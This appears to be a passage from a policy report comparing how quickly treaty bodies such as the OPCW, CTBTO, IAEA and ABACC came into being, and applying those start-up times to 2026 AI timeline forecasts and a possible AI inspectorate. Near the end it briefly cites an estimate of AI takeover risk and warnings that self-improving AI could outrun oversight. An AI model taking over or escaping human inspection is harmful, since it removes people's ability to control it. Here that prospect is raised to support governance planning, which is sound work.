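Even if every government is eventually willing to ratify, waiting for all of them takes much longer than waiting for half. A simple model illustrates how much longer, though it is not a forecast.

Suppose that each government ratifies independently of the others, and that its chance of ratifying in the next month stays the same until it does. Its waiting time then follows an exponential distribution, with an average of *m* years.

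If *n* states have yet to ratify, the first ratification arrives after *m*/*n* years on average, because any of them can provide it. The next takes *m*/(*n* − 1) years, as one fewer state is left, and so on. The expected wait for the *k*-th ratification is the sum of these steps:

*m* × (1/*n* + 1/(*n* − 1) + … + 1/(*n* − *k* + 1))

For 65 of the CWC's 130 first signatories, the sum comes to about 0.69*m*. The actual wait was 3.8 years, so *m* is about 5.5 years.

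For a treaty that needs all 44 of 44 states, the sum runs down to 1/1 and, with the same *m*, comes to about 4.37*m*, or 24 years. That is more than six times as long as the wait for any 65 states, even though the governments are no less willing and fewer ratifications are needed. The last five states account for more than half of the wait, because so few states are left that could ratify next.

The figure of 24 years depends on which states are counted. Eight of the first 65 states to ratify the CWC signed it later than the 130 first signatories. Using only the other 57 raises *m* to about 6.6 years and the wait for all 44 states to about 29 years.

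The arithmetic does not explain why the CTBT is still not in force after thirty years. If *m* is 5.5 years, a given state has less than a one in 200 chance of still being outside after that time. On average, 0.2 of the 44 states would be missing, or about 0.5 with the higher value of *m*, but nine are. The model leaves out governments that refuse outright, and most of the nine look more like refusals than slow paperwork.

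Refusals matter far more when every named state must ratify. Suppose, again for illustration, that each state has a 5 per cent chance of never ratifying. The chance that all 44 eventually ratify is then 0.95 to the power of 44, or about 10 per cent. For a treaty that needs 65 of 130 states, the same refusal rate lengthens the expected wait only from 3.8 years to about 4.1.

The model is wrong in two other ways. It predicts about 21 ratifications of the CWC by the end of 1993, but there were only four, because governments needed time to prepare before they could ratify. It also treats governments' decisions as independent, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that some states link their ratification of the test ban to that of the United States. American ratification might therefore lead several other states to ratify, perhaps including Russia, which would shorten the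 wait. But while the United States stays out, several governments have a reason to stay out too.

### How long other treaties have waited

The CWC was slow to enter into force compared with other treaties. KEI, an American organisation that works on intellectual property, compared how long about fifty treaties took to go from adoption to entry into force. Its table gives the wrong year for the landmine ban, 2009 instead of 1999. With that corrected, the 19 treaties that were not about intellectual property took 2.9 years on average, and half of them took 1.8 years or less. These figures leave out treaties that have never entered into force, so they make the treaty route look somewhat faster than it is.

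| Treaty, with year of adoption | Ratifications required | Years from adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Rights of the child (1989) | 20 | 0.8 |
| Paris climate agreement (2015) | 55, covering 55 per cent of emissions | 0.9 |
| Landmine ban (1997) | 40 | 1.5 |
| Tobacco control (2003) | 40 | 1.8 |
| UN climate convention (1992) | 50 | 1.9 |
| Persistent organic pollutants (2001) | 50 | 3.0 |
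| CWC (1992) | 65 | 4.7 |
| Economic and social rights (1966) | 35 | 9.0 |
| Law of treaties (1969) | 35 | 10.7 |
| CTBT (1996) | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |

The dates for the Paris agreement come from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

The number of ratifications required explains little of this variation. The two treaties that took longest to enter into force needed only 35 each, while the UN climate convention needed 50 and took less than two years. The CWC needed the most ratifications of any treaty in the table that set only a number, but it also imposed heavier obligations than most of these treaties. Its members had to accept inspectors in private factories and destroy any chemical weapons they had.

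In *Delayed Ratification*, Haftel and Thompson (2011) found that, across a large number of bilateral investment treaties, countries took longer to ratify where domestic legal hurdles were greater. Those treaties are much simpler than an arms control agreement and each involves only two governments, so the effect may differ in size for arms control. The finding is consistent with the American case, where a two-thirds requirement allowed a determined minority to hold up the CWC for more than three years.

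Some governments that face few legal hurdles have also stayed out, so those hurdles can't be the only reason. Karlas (2023), in *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons*, notes that many states have joined treaties on weapons such as landmines very late or not at all, and argues that theories of how those treaties came about do not adequately explain which governments ratify them.

A low threshold also has a drawback, as the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows. Governments adopted it in 2017, and it came into force in 2021, once 50 states had ratified it. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that 101 countries have joined or are in the process of joining. They include none of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, and none of the NATO members, Japan, South Korea or Australia, which rely on American weapons for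 protection. The treaty's supporters did not have to wait for the nuclear powers, but the treaty binds none of them.

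## Ways treaty makers have shortened the wait

The OPCW, the chemical weapons agency, began its first inspection 33 days after its treaty entered into force. UNSCOM took 67 days from the Council's vote. The OPCW was quicker because the treaty's signatories had written procedures, bought equipment and trained inspectors while waiting for ratifications.

Governments have also saved time by applying treaties before ratifying them, requiring the consent of only a few states, and giving new tasks to existing agencies. Most of these shortcuts had drawbacks, such as a small membership or weak inspections.

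### Building the chemical weapons agency early

The states that signed the CWC in Paris in January 1993 also passed a resolution creating a preparatory commission. It first met in The Hague on 8 February, 26 days after the treaty opened for signature, without waiting for any government to ratify the treaty. Signatories can therefore set up a temporary organisation almost as fast as the Security Council set up UNSCOM, which took 16 days from the vote. Unlike UNSCOM, a preparatory commission has no right to inspect anyone.

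The OPCW Preparatory Commission had 162 member states by the end and took every decision by consensus, according to its *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1997). Twenty groups of specialists worked on verification and related technical questions, including laboratory analysis and protecting companies' secrets.

Recruitment was awkward to plan because nobody knew when the 65th state would ratify. The commission risked paying inspectors to wait if it hired them too early, and opening the agency without any if it hired them too late. The members solved this by splitting the work into two phases. In the first, a core staff of up to 123 people did the preparatory work. A second budget and 106 more posts would become available on the day of the 65th ratification, 180 days before the treaty took effect.

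Hungary's ratification on 31 October 1996 released that second budget, 30.4 million Dutch guilders. In early January 1997, 148 trainee inspectors started their courses. The commission had bought about 15,000 items of equipment, and the trainees were using three-quarters of them. The commission thus used the treaty's 180-day delay to turn its plans into an inspectorate.

The OPCW's first inspection began on 1 June 1997 at an American plant that was already destroying chemical weapons. By 28 November its inspectors had completed 115 inspections and visits in 21 countries, according to its *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (1997). The treaty gave them six months for the initial inspections of weapons sites, and the Director-General said they had largely met that target.

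The commission's consensus rule let any member block a decision, and in April 1997 it handed over a long list of unresolved questions about verification, organisation and technical cooperation. Kisselev, a Russian diplomat in The Hague, complained in *Russia and the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the commission had failed to solve many of the problems left over from the Geneva talks. But the Arms Control Association reported that the agency's first conference approved more than 70 decisions, most of which the commission had already taken. Without that work, the new members would have had to negotiate those decisions after the treaty took effect.

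The commission was also short of money. Two weeks before the treaty entered into force, 97 governments still owed contributions to the second budget, and the unpaid sum was more than a third of that budget. The commission had filled 175 of its 229 posts.

The member governments were less prepared than the inspectors. Each had to declare any chemical weapons and relevant factories within 30 days, and inspectors relied on these declarations to know where to go. Only 31 of the 87 founding members met the deadline, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998). Planners had assumed three countries would declare chemical weapons, but eight declared weapons or past production, even before Russia joined. The electronic system for storing declarations was not ready, so staff handled them all on paper.

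The inspectors also spent 77 per cent of their working days that year in the United States, mostly watching the destruction of American weapons. They carried out no challenge inspections. The commission's preparations made a quick start possible, but it also helped that the United States, where most of the inspection work was, was willing to let the inspectors in.

### The test ban's unfinished agency

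The CTBT's signatories founded their preparatory commission on 19 November 1996, 56 days after the treaty opened for signature. Its secretariat started work in Vienna the following March. The verification system must be operational when the treaty enters into force, so the commission had to start building it straight away. This preparatory work has now gone on for thirty years.

The commission's monitoring network is meant to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the network's condition at the end of 2025.

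| Condition | Stations |
|---|---|
| Certified as meeting the technical requirements | 293 |
| Installed but not yet certified | 8 |
| Under construction | 2 |
| Contract under negotiation | 5 |
| Not started | 13 |

Ninety-one per cent of the network's planned stations were certified, as were 14 of the laboratories. The organisation had a budget of $139.3 million and 325 staff on fixed-term contracts, two-thirds of whom worked on verification. Its budgets from 1997 to 2025 totalled about $3.1 billion, of which around 80 per cent went on verification, according to CTBTO (2025).

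The network's stations detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea carried out between 2006 and 2017. The first, in October 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, and the network was then only a little over half built. More than twenty seismic stations still detected the explosion, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon that matched a release from the test site.

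After North Korea's second test, in 2009, no station found radioactive gas. The seismic evidence pointed clearly to an explosion, but shock waves alone cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear. Few people doubted that this one was, since North Korea had announced the test. If the explosion were smaller and the government denied testing, the missing gas would matter a great deal, and inspectors would have to look for evidence on the ground.

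Inspections cannot take place yet, because the executive council that would authorise them will not exist until the treaty enters into force. The commission can collect data and send them to governments, which have to judge for themselves whether anyone has broken the ban.

The commission prepares for inspections anyway. In 2025 it had 96 people in inspector training, another 140 on a roster, and 33 staff in its inspection division. Governments were still working on the draft inspection manual. Sri Lanka was due to host a full-scale exercise but told the commission in February 2025 that it could not, and Namibia agreed to host it in 2026.

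Even the monitoring depends on states' goodwill. Of the 89 countries that host stations or laboratories, only 50 have signed an agreement with the commission on how it may run them, covering matters such as tax and customs exemptions for equipment, and 42 of those agreements are in force. By the end of 2025 the commission had collected about 84 per cent of that year's contributions, down from about 95 per cent a year earlier. After decades of preparatory work, some equipment is past its intended life, so the commission has to pay for replacements before it has finished building the network. Its members nevertheless froze the 2026 budget in cash terms.

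A long-lived commission may also reduce the pressure on governments to ratify, because every signatory can receive the network's data. China, which has signed the treaty but not ratified it, hosts the only station the commission newly certified in 2025. Its participation improves the network, but China already gets much of what the treaty offers without accepting inspections. In 1997, by contrast, governments that stayed out of the CWC lost their say in how the OPCW would work. Nobody can show that the CTBT would have more ratifications without its commission, and the nine governments holding it up have stronger reasons for not ratifying than their access to seismic data. Still, a commission with an expiry date, or one that limited some services to states that had ratified, would have kept more pressure on them.

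### Applying a treaty before it is in force

A preparatory commission gets an agency ready, but the treaty's duties start later. Provisional application lets governments start carrying out some or all of those duties before the treaty enters into force, if its text allows this or the negotiating states agree to it some other way. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, a government can stop by telling the others that it does not intend to become a party.

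The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lasted longest on this basis. In 1947, 23 governments met in Geneva to cut tariffs and draft the charter of a new International Trade Organization. They finished the tariff agreement first, on 30 October. They did not want to wait for the charter because the American president's authority to cut tariffs without a new vote in Congress would run out in mid-1948, and traders might hold back orders once they heard lower tariffs were coming.

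The governments therefore signed a short protocol on provisional application. The United States, Britain, France and several others began to apply the agreement on 1 January 1948, 63 days after settling its text, and most of the rest followed that year. For the agreement to enter into force properly, governments with 85 per cent of the group's trade had to accept it, and they never did. The American government gave up on the trade organisation's charter in 1950, and the GATT remained provisional until the World Trade Organization succeeded it in 1995.

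The shortcut weakened the GATT somewhat. Governments had to follow many of its rules only as far as their existing laws allowed, so they could keep old protectionist laws. They could also leave on 60 days' notice. The agreement had no organisation of its own, and its staff formally belonged to an interim commission for the trade organisation that never came into being.

Provisional application can create serious obligations. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994, applied it provisionally and never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion under the treaty to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, and Russia fought the award in the Dutch courts for more than a decade. That case will probably make government lawyers wary of treating provisional application as an easy first step.

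Domestic law is the main obstacle to applying an inspection treaty provisionally. Governments could cut tariffs in 1948 under powers they already had, but most would need new legislation to send foreign inspectors into a private company, and passing it is one reason ratification is slow. Provisional application works better for sites that the state itself controls. Syria applied the CWC provisionally for a month in 2013 before the treaty took effect for it, and inspectors began work at its military sites in that time.

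The CTBT has no clause on provisional application. Its supporters could still try to apply it provisionally among themselves, but the arrangement would bind only the states that joined, and inspectors would gain no new access to Russia or China.

### Few parties and low thresholds

Argentina and Brazil signed an agreement on 18 July 1991 that created a joint nuclear inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). According to ABACC, both congresses approved the agreement, and it entered into force that December, less than five months after signature.

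Argentina and Brazil had done most of the persuading before the treaty. They had rival nuclear programmes and signed their first cooperation agreement in May 1980. According to ABACC, their presidents set up a joint working group in 1985, visited each other's uranium enrichment sites in 1987 and 1988, and issued a declaration in November 1990 approving a common system for keeping account of nuclear material. Nuclear Engineering International dates the start of reciprocal inspections to that declaration, eight months before the treaty was signed. The treaty entered into force five months after signing, which was thirteen months after the declaration and more than eleven years after the first cooperation agreement.

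The inspectorate is small, and the two governments pay for it. NTI describes a core of about ten professional staff and 100 inspectors on loan from the two countries. Other governments might reasonably have worried that two neighbours checking each other would overlook things. A second agreement, which added the IAEA, addressed this by requiring the two agencies to reach independent conclusions. The parties signed it on 13 December 1991, but it did not enter into force until 4 March 1994, almost 27 months later. That was more than five times as long as the same two countries' first agreement took, so having few parties does not guarantee speed.

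The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was also a two-party treaty with inspections. It abolished US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it on 8 December 1987. The US Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988, 176 days after signature. Inspections began on 1 July.

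This quick finish came six years after negotiations opened in November 1981. The Soviet delegation walked out in 1983, when American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe, and talks did not resume until March 1985.

The American and Soviet governments each sent their own inspectors to the other's sites instead of creating an international inspectorate. In January 1988, before the Senate had voted on the treaty, the American government set up a national agency to train its inspectors and escort the Soviet ones. The agency did much the same job as a preparatory commission, but one government could create it alone. This arrangement suits two powers of similar standing. Most countries could not afford to inspect all the others, and would probably not trust the superpowers to do it for them.

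#### Why a low threshold is different

A treaty with two parties and a treaty that needs only a few ratifications both sound easy to bring into force, but they save time for different reasons. Suppose again that governments ratify at random, each after an average of 5.5 years, the figure that fits the CWC's first signatories. If a treaty needs both of two named states, the expected wait is

5.5 × (1/2 + 1/1) ≈ 8.3 years

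If it needs any three of 62 states, the expected wait is

5.5 × (1/62 + 1/61 + 1/60) ≈ 0.27 years, or about three months

A treaty that needs only three ratifications can enter into force quickly even if its supporters are no keener than average, because the date depends on the three fastest governments. A treaty between two states needs both to ratify, so its date depends on the slower one. Argentina and Brazil were fast because both already wanted the inspectorate when they signed. For a treaty with few members, choosing states that already want the new body therefore matters more than keeping their number down.

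#### The IAEA's mixed rule

The IAEA's founders set a low threshold for its statute to enter into force, 18 ratifications, but required at least three of them to come from a list of important states: Britain, Canada, France, the Soviet Union and the United States. President Eisenhower proposed the agency at the United Nations on 8 December 1953. A conference of 81 states adopted the statute on 23 October 1956, and it entered into force 279 days later, on 29 July 1957.

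That rule falls between the CWC's and the CTBT's. The agency could not start without most of the leading nuclear countries, but no single one could hold it up. Under a similar rule, a few holdouts could not have blocked the test ban, but the nine among its 44 named states still would have if the rule had required nearly all 44 to ratify.

The IAEA became a legal body less than four years after Eisenhower's speech, which is quick for a treaty organisation with a worldwide membership. Its founders saved time by putting off the most difficult commitment, so governments did not have to accept inspections when they joined. The agency could inspect only projects it had helped, or sites that governments had agreed to place under its safeguards. Its board adopted its first inspection rules in 1961, and inspectors made their first visit in 1962, more than eight years after the speech. The agency gained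 broad access to the nuclear programmes of states without nuclear weapons only in the 1970s, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Chernobyl and an agency that already existed

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge the accident until after Swedish instruments detected the fallout. A treaty on reporting such accidents was in force six months and a day after the explosion.

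| Date in 1986 | Step | Days since the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April | Reactor explodes | 0 |
| 21 May | IAEA's board decides to convene experts to draft a treaty | 25 |
| 21 July | Government experts start drafting | 86 |
| 15 August | They agree on the text by consensus | 111 |
| 26 September | IAEA's members adopt it and open it for signature | 153 |
| 27 October | It enters into force | 184 |

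Experts from 62 countries, including the Soviet Union and the United States, drafted two texts in less than four weeks, one on early notification and one on emergency assistance, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). They worked by consensus, as did the Conference on Disarmament, which had by then been discussing chemical weapons for 18 years.

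The existing agency let them skip several stages. Its board could call a meeting without first negotiating over which forum to use. It had a building, a secretariat and a conference of members that could adopt a treaty. It had also published voluntary guidelines on accident reporting and mutual assistance before Chernobyl, so the experts had material to work from.

The rest of the time saved came from the rules of the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which entered into force 30 days after three states consented to it. A government could consent by signature alone, without ratifying, and three did so on the day the treaty opened for signature. Other states could declare that they would apply it provisionally.

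The convention on emergency assistance had the same drafters and threshold but did not enter into force until February 1987, after a delay of five months, which is still short. It required more of governments, which had to work out how foreign teams would operate on their territory and who would pay.

A treaty that needs only three states to enter into force may bind very few governments at first. The Early Notification Convention was of little use until countries with reactors joined, and the Soviet Union ratified it only in December 1986. The early start did not harm membership. The convention now has 136 parties, four of which are international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

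But the duties were light. A government must report an accident at a civilian or military reactor, or at other listed facilities, if radioactive material may spread to another country and affect safety there. It must give the time, the place and any data that would help other countries protect themselves. Governments "may" report accidents that the list does not cover, such as those involving nuclear weapons, but they do not have to. The IAEA passes the information on, but it has no power under this convention to inspect the reactor or check whether the report is true.

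Governments took much longer to agree on how to prevent accidents. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996, ten and a half years after Chernobyl. It still contains no compulsory inspections. Each member reports on its own safety measures, and the others review the report. By contrast, governments had accepted a duty to report accidents within six months of Chernobyl. The same existing agency helped with both treaties, so the difference probably lies in what governments were willing to accept. A shock quickly makes them willing to share information, but does much less to make them accept outside control of their industry.

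### The partial test ban: dropping inspections

Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States went further in 1963 and dropped inspections. For years they had disagreed over how many on-site inspections a full test ban should allow. By early 1963 the American government wanted seven a year, and the Soviet government offered no more than three.

Inspections mattered mainly for underground tests, which people at a distance could confuse with earthquakes. Tests in the atmosphere left radioactive debris that each country could detect with its own aircraft and instruments. When the three governments met in Moscow on 15 July, they set underground tests aside and negotiated a ban on the rest. They initialled a text ten days later. Only these three states had to ratify the treaty, and it entered into force on 10 October, 87 days after the talks opened.

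The treaty reduced fallout, which had worried the public most, but it did not stop the arms race. Both superpowers moved their testing underground and carried out most of their nuclear tests after 1963. The treaty also reduced the pressure to solve the harder problem of a total ban.

The partial ban was fast for three reasons: three governments wrote it, the same three could bring it into force, and nobody had to design an inspectorate. We cannot measure how much each reason contributed, but the small number of governments can't have been enough by itself, because the same three had been discussing a total ban with inspections since 1958 without agreeing on one.

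### What each treaty gave up

| Treaty or body | Triggering event | Agreed text | Legal existence | First inspection | Full operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWC and OPCW | Working group, March 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997 | June 1997 | 1998 at the earliest |
| CTBT and CTBTO | Negotiating mandate, August 1993 | September 1996 | Only as a preparatory commission, since November 1996 | None | Not reached |
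| GATT | American trade proposals, December 1945 | October 1947 | Provisional, from January 1948 | Not intended | January 1948 |
| ABACC | Joint declaration, November 1990 | July 1991 | December 1991 | 1992 | March 1994, with the IAEA |
| INF Treaty | Talks open, November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988, with no new international body | July 1988 | By September 1988 |
| IAEA | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 1962 | 1970s |
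| Early notification | Chernobyl, April 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986, with no new body | Not intended | October 1986 |
| Partial test ban | Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | July 1963 | October 1963, with no new body | Not intended | October 1963 |

Argentina and Brazil kept intrusive inspections but gave up a wide membership. The United States and the Soviet Union did the same in the INF treaty, and also did without an international agency. The IAEA's founders got both a wide membership and a new agency, but inspectors had to wait for the right to visit most sites. The early notification convention and the partial test ban treaty included neither inspections nor a new body, and they were the two fastest treaties from trigger to entry into force. The GATT's members accepted weaker rules and an organisation that barely existed in law.

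The founders gave up less by setting up the two preparatory commissions, which did not change the treaties' terms, but the commissions also saved less time. A commission can shorten the period between entry into force and the first inspection from years to weeks, as the CWC's did, but it cannot make any government ratify.

Of these treaties that have entered into force, only the CWC combines nearly worldwide membership, compulsory inspections and a new agency. It also took much longer than any of the others.

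## How much time AI forecasts leave and how far diplomacy has got

Several of the forecasters who follow AI most closely now expect its decisive advances in 2027 or 2028. Governments have discussed AI in the Security Council, signed declarations and opened a treaty for signature, but they have not created an international body that can inspect an AI company.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The shortest prominent AI timelines (forecasts of AI's future abilities) come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives dates for two milestones. The first, "superhuman AI researcher", is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The second, "top-expert-dominating AI", is AI that is better than top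 human experts at virtually all tasks.

All the authors think the first will probably arrive in 2027, and put the chance of the second arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development by much.

The main reason for these dates was a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, on the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent.

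They then estimated the date of the first milestone in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up in software research from each gain in model ability | July or December 2027 |
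| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Use a simple model of AI improving AI software, by the researcher Tom Davidson | 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use the same few measurements, many of them from Anthropic. The February date moves later if the model also has to match an estimate of the speed-up in May 2026. The paper was published quickly, and it says that the modelling may contain errors but that these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

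A chart in Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) puts the authors' individual forecasts for the second milestone between September 2027 and September 2028. According to the newsletter, most of the evidence still comes from AI companies.

Two founders of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also expect major advances soon, but they use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI). Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, and provisionally at 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He means an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can, which is a lower bar than beating top experts. Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, which points to 2028 or 2029, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026). Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

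Earlier in 2026, Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes, collected five forecasts of when AI would be much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no slowdown and no catastrophe. The median dates were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050, so the middle one was 2031. Individual ranges were very wide. One forecaster gave a 10 per cent chance of reaching this level by October 2027, while at least one left open that it might never happen. In November, the news site Nextgov/FCW reported that Sentinel had moved its date to about 2028.

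### The case for longer timelines

Some people who accept METR's findings still think the AI Futures Project's forecasts are too early. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He is cautious because past observations are noisy, and with exponential growth a small error in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

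In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would transform the economy over decades, because people, companies and public institutions adopt new technology slowly even when it works. Rapid progress in the laboratory doesn't refute this argument, which is about how quickly people adopt the technology. But the argument is weaker for the danger that most worries the AI Futures Project, because a company that uses AI to automate its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to change how they work.

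Recent experience is also a reason not to add many years to AI forecasts to be safe. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and the progress they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

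If Hassabis's forecast were off by the same factor of one to three, his two to three years would become two to nine, ending in 2035 at the latest. Nobody has tested the factor over periods that long, so this only shows how much error is possible even with a fairly good record.

The forecasts are unstable. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made little change to their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt somewhat more confident, but they revised the dates sharply less than three months later. Diplomatic plans based on the August forecast would have been out of date before most UN committees could have met to discuss it. The next revision could move the dates in either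 direction.

### What the body has to be ready for

Governments can use a forecast to set a deadline for founding the body only once they have decided what the body is for. Mowshowitz lists several events that people mean by "timelines", including the first AI with a given ability, its first effects on the physical world, the point at which humans have stopped taking part in AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. These events could be months or years apart.

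A body that checks how companies train their most capable models has to be working before AI takes over AI research, because after that, progress could outrun the inspectors. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported in September that AI pioneers were warning about this. A body that collects accident reports has a looser deadline, because it would be useful whenever it started, though more useful before a serious accident than after one.

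"AGI" is a poor trigger for any of these jobs. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. If the word is used as they use it, any body that had to be ready before AGI is already late. Drafters would do better to choose a trigger that inspectors can check, such as the share of a company's research that AI carries out.

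Some forecasters also see danger before any of the dates above. Way Into AI reports that Paul Christiano, who invented a widely used method of training AI from human feedback, put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". If that estimate is right, every month without an oversight body carries some risk, whatever the median forecast is.

### Planning windows of one, two, five and ten years

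The latest safe founding date is the date of the danger minus the time the body needs to start work:

latest founding date = date of the danger − start-up time

UNSCOM's first chemical inspection came 67 days after the Security Council's vote. Its monitoring system would have taken at least 506 days from the same vote, even if Iraq had accepted it at once. The table applies both start-up times to windows that open in December 2026.

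| Window ends | Forecasts that fall within it | Latest vote, if the body must make a first inspection | Latest vote, if it must have monitoring in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues); minimal AGI (Legg) | September 2027 | July 2026, already past |
| December 2028 | AI better than top experts (the latest date among Lifland's group); Sentinel's revised date | September 2028 | July 2027 |
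| December 2031 | AGI (Hassabis); superintelligence (Patel); Sentinel's earlier date | September 2031 | July 2030 |
| December 2036 | Forecasts that slip by five years or more | September 2036 | July 2035 |

So if the one-year window is right, it is already too late to found a body that needs an UNSCOM-style monitoring system, but there is still time to found one that sends a few specialists to a known site.

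The start-up times come from Iraq and could be too long or too short for AI. The largest training runs need huge data centres, which are hard to hide and much rarer than chemical plants. But inspectors would have to invent most of their methods, and UNSCOM was slowest in biology, where it had the fewest specialists to borrow. UNSCOM was also dealing with a defeated country under embargo.

A body that is ready on the median forecast date has an even chance of being late. On the estimates by Lifland and colleagues, a body that started work on 1 January 2028 would have a 35 to 65 per cent chance of starting after the arrival of AI that beats top experts. Governments that want to keep the chance of being late to one in ten have to plan for the early end of the forecast range. Among Sentinel's forecasters, the earliest date for that end of the range was October 2027, and the group has since shortened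 its timelines.

Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. Work on a sturdier body that takes longer to found would be useful if AI develops later than forecast, which is not unlikely.

Governments and companies can also change how much time is left. The forecasts mostly assume no deliberate slowdown, and some people in the industry now want one. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) by six weeks, to January 2027. Anthropic also asked the US Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve later ones. OpenAI and Britain's prime minister then also called for a slower pace.

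A 90-day wait would have given UNSCOM enough time to get from the Council's vote to its first chemical inspection. Of the treaties described so far, only the partial test ban went from opening talks to entry into force within that time. It took 87 days and had no inspectors. A 90-day wait would therefore help a body that was already close to starting. To give a treaty enough time, governments would have to keep renewing the wait, and they would probably need a way to check that companies in other countries were waiting too.

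### The Security Council: meetings without a resolution

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, under a British presidency. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body modelled on organisations such as the IAEA. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, supported a central coordinating role for the UN. Russia's delegate questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI and said specialised forums were already doing so.

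Russia's objection matters legally as well as politically. The Security Council must find a threat to the peace before it can impose binding measures, and Russia, a permanent member that considers AI a subject for experts, is unlikely to vote for that finding.

The Council discussed AI again in December 2024, when the United States held its presidency, and on 24 September 2025. At the September meeting the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Two months earlier China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters in Shanghai.

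The disagreement is about more than wording, because the United States objected to the kind of institution that China wanted to host. China's support for a UN role doesn't mean it would accept inspections, since a government can favour a coordinating body and still keep inspectors out of its laboratories. The United States, China and Russia could each veto a resolution founding an inspectorate.

The Council met on AI again on 23 September 2026 to hear a briefing on frontier AI. More than three years after its first meeting on AI, it has not founded a body for AI.

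The General Assembly has gone further, although it can't bind states in this way. In September 2024 its members agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on how to govern it. The Assembly adopted the resolution creating both eleven months later, on 26 August 2025. The panel's 40 experts assess published research and report to governments, but they have no right to enter a company or demand its data. The panel gives the UN its own group of people who understand the technology, whereas UNSCOM had to borrow experts from the Geneva talks. However, most of the panel's members are not inspectors and have not been trained as inspectors.

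### Agreements short of a treaty

The United States and China have made some progress in direct talks. In November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva six months later. In November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

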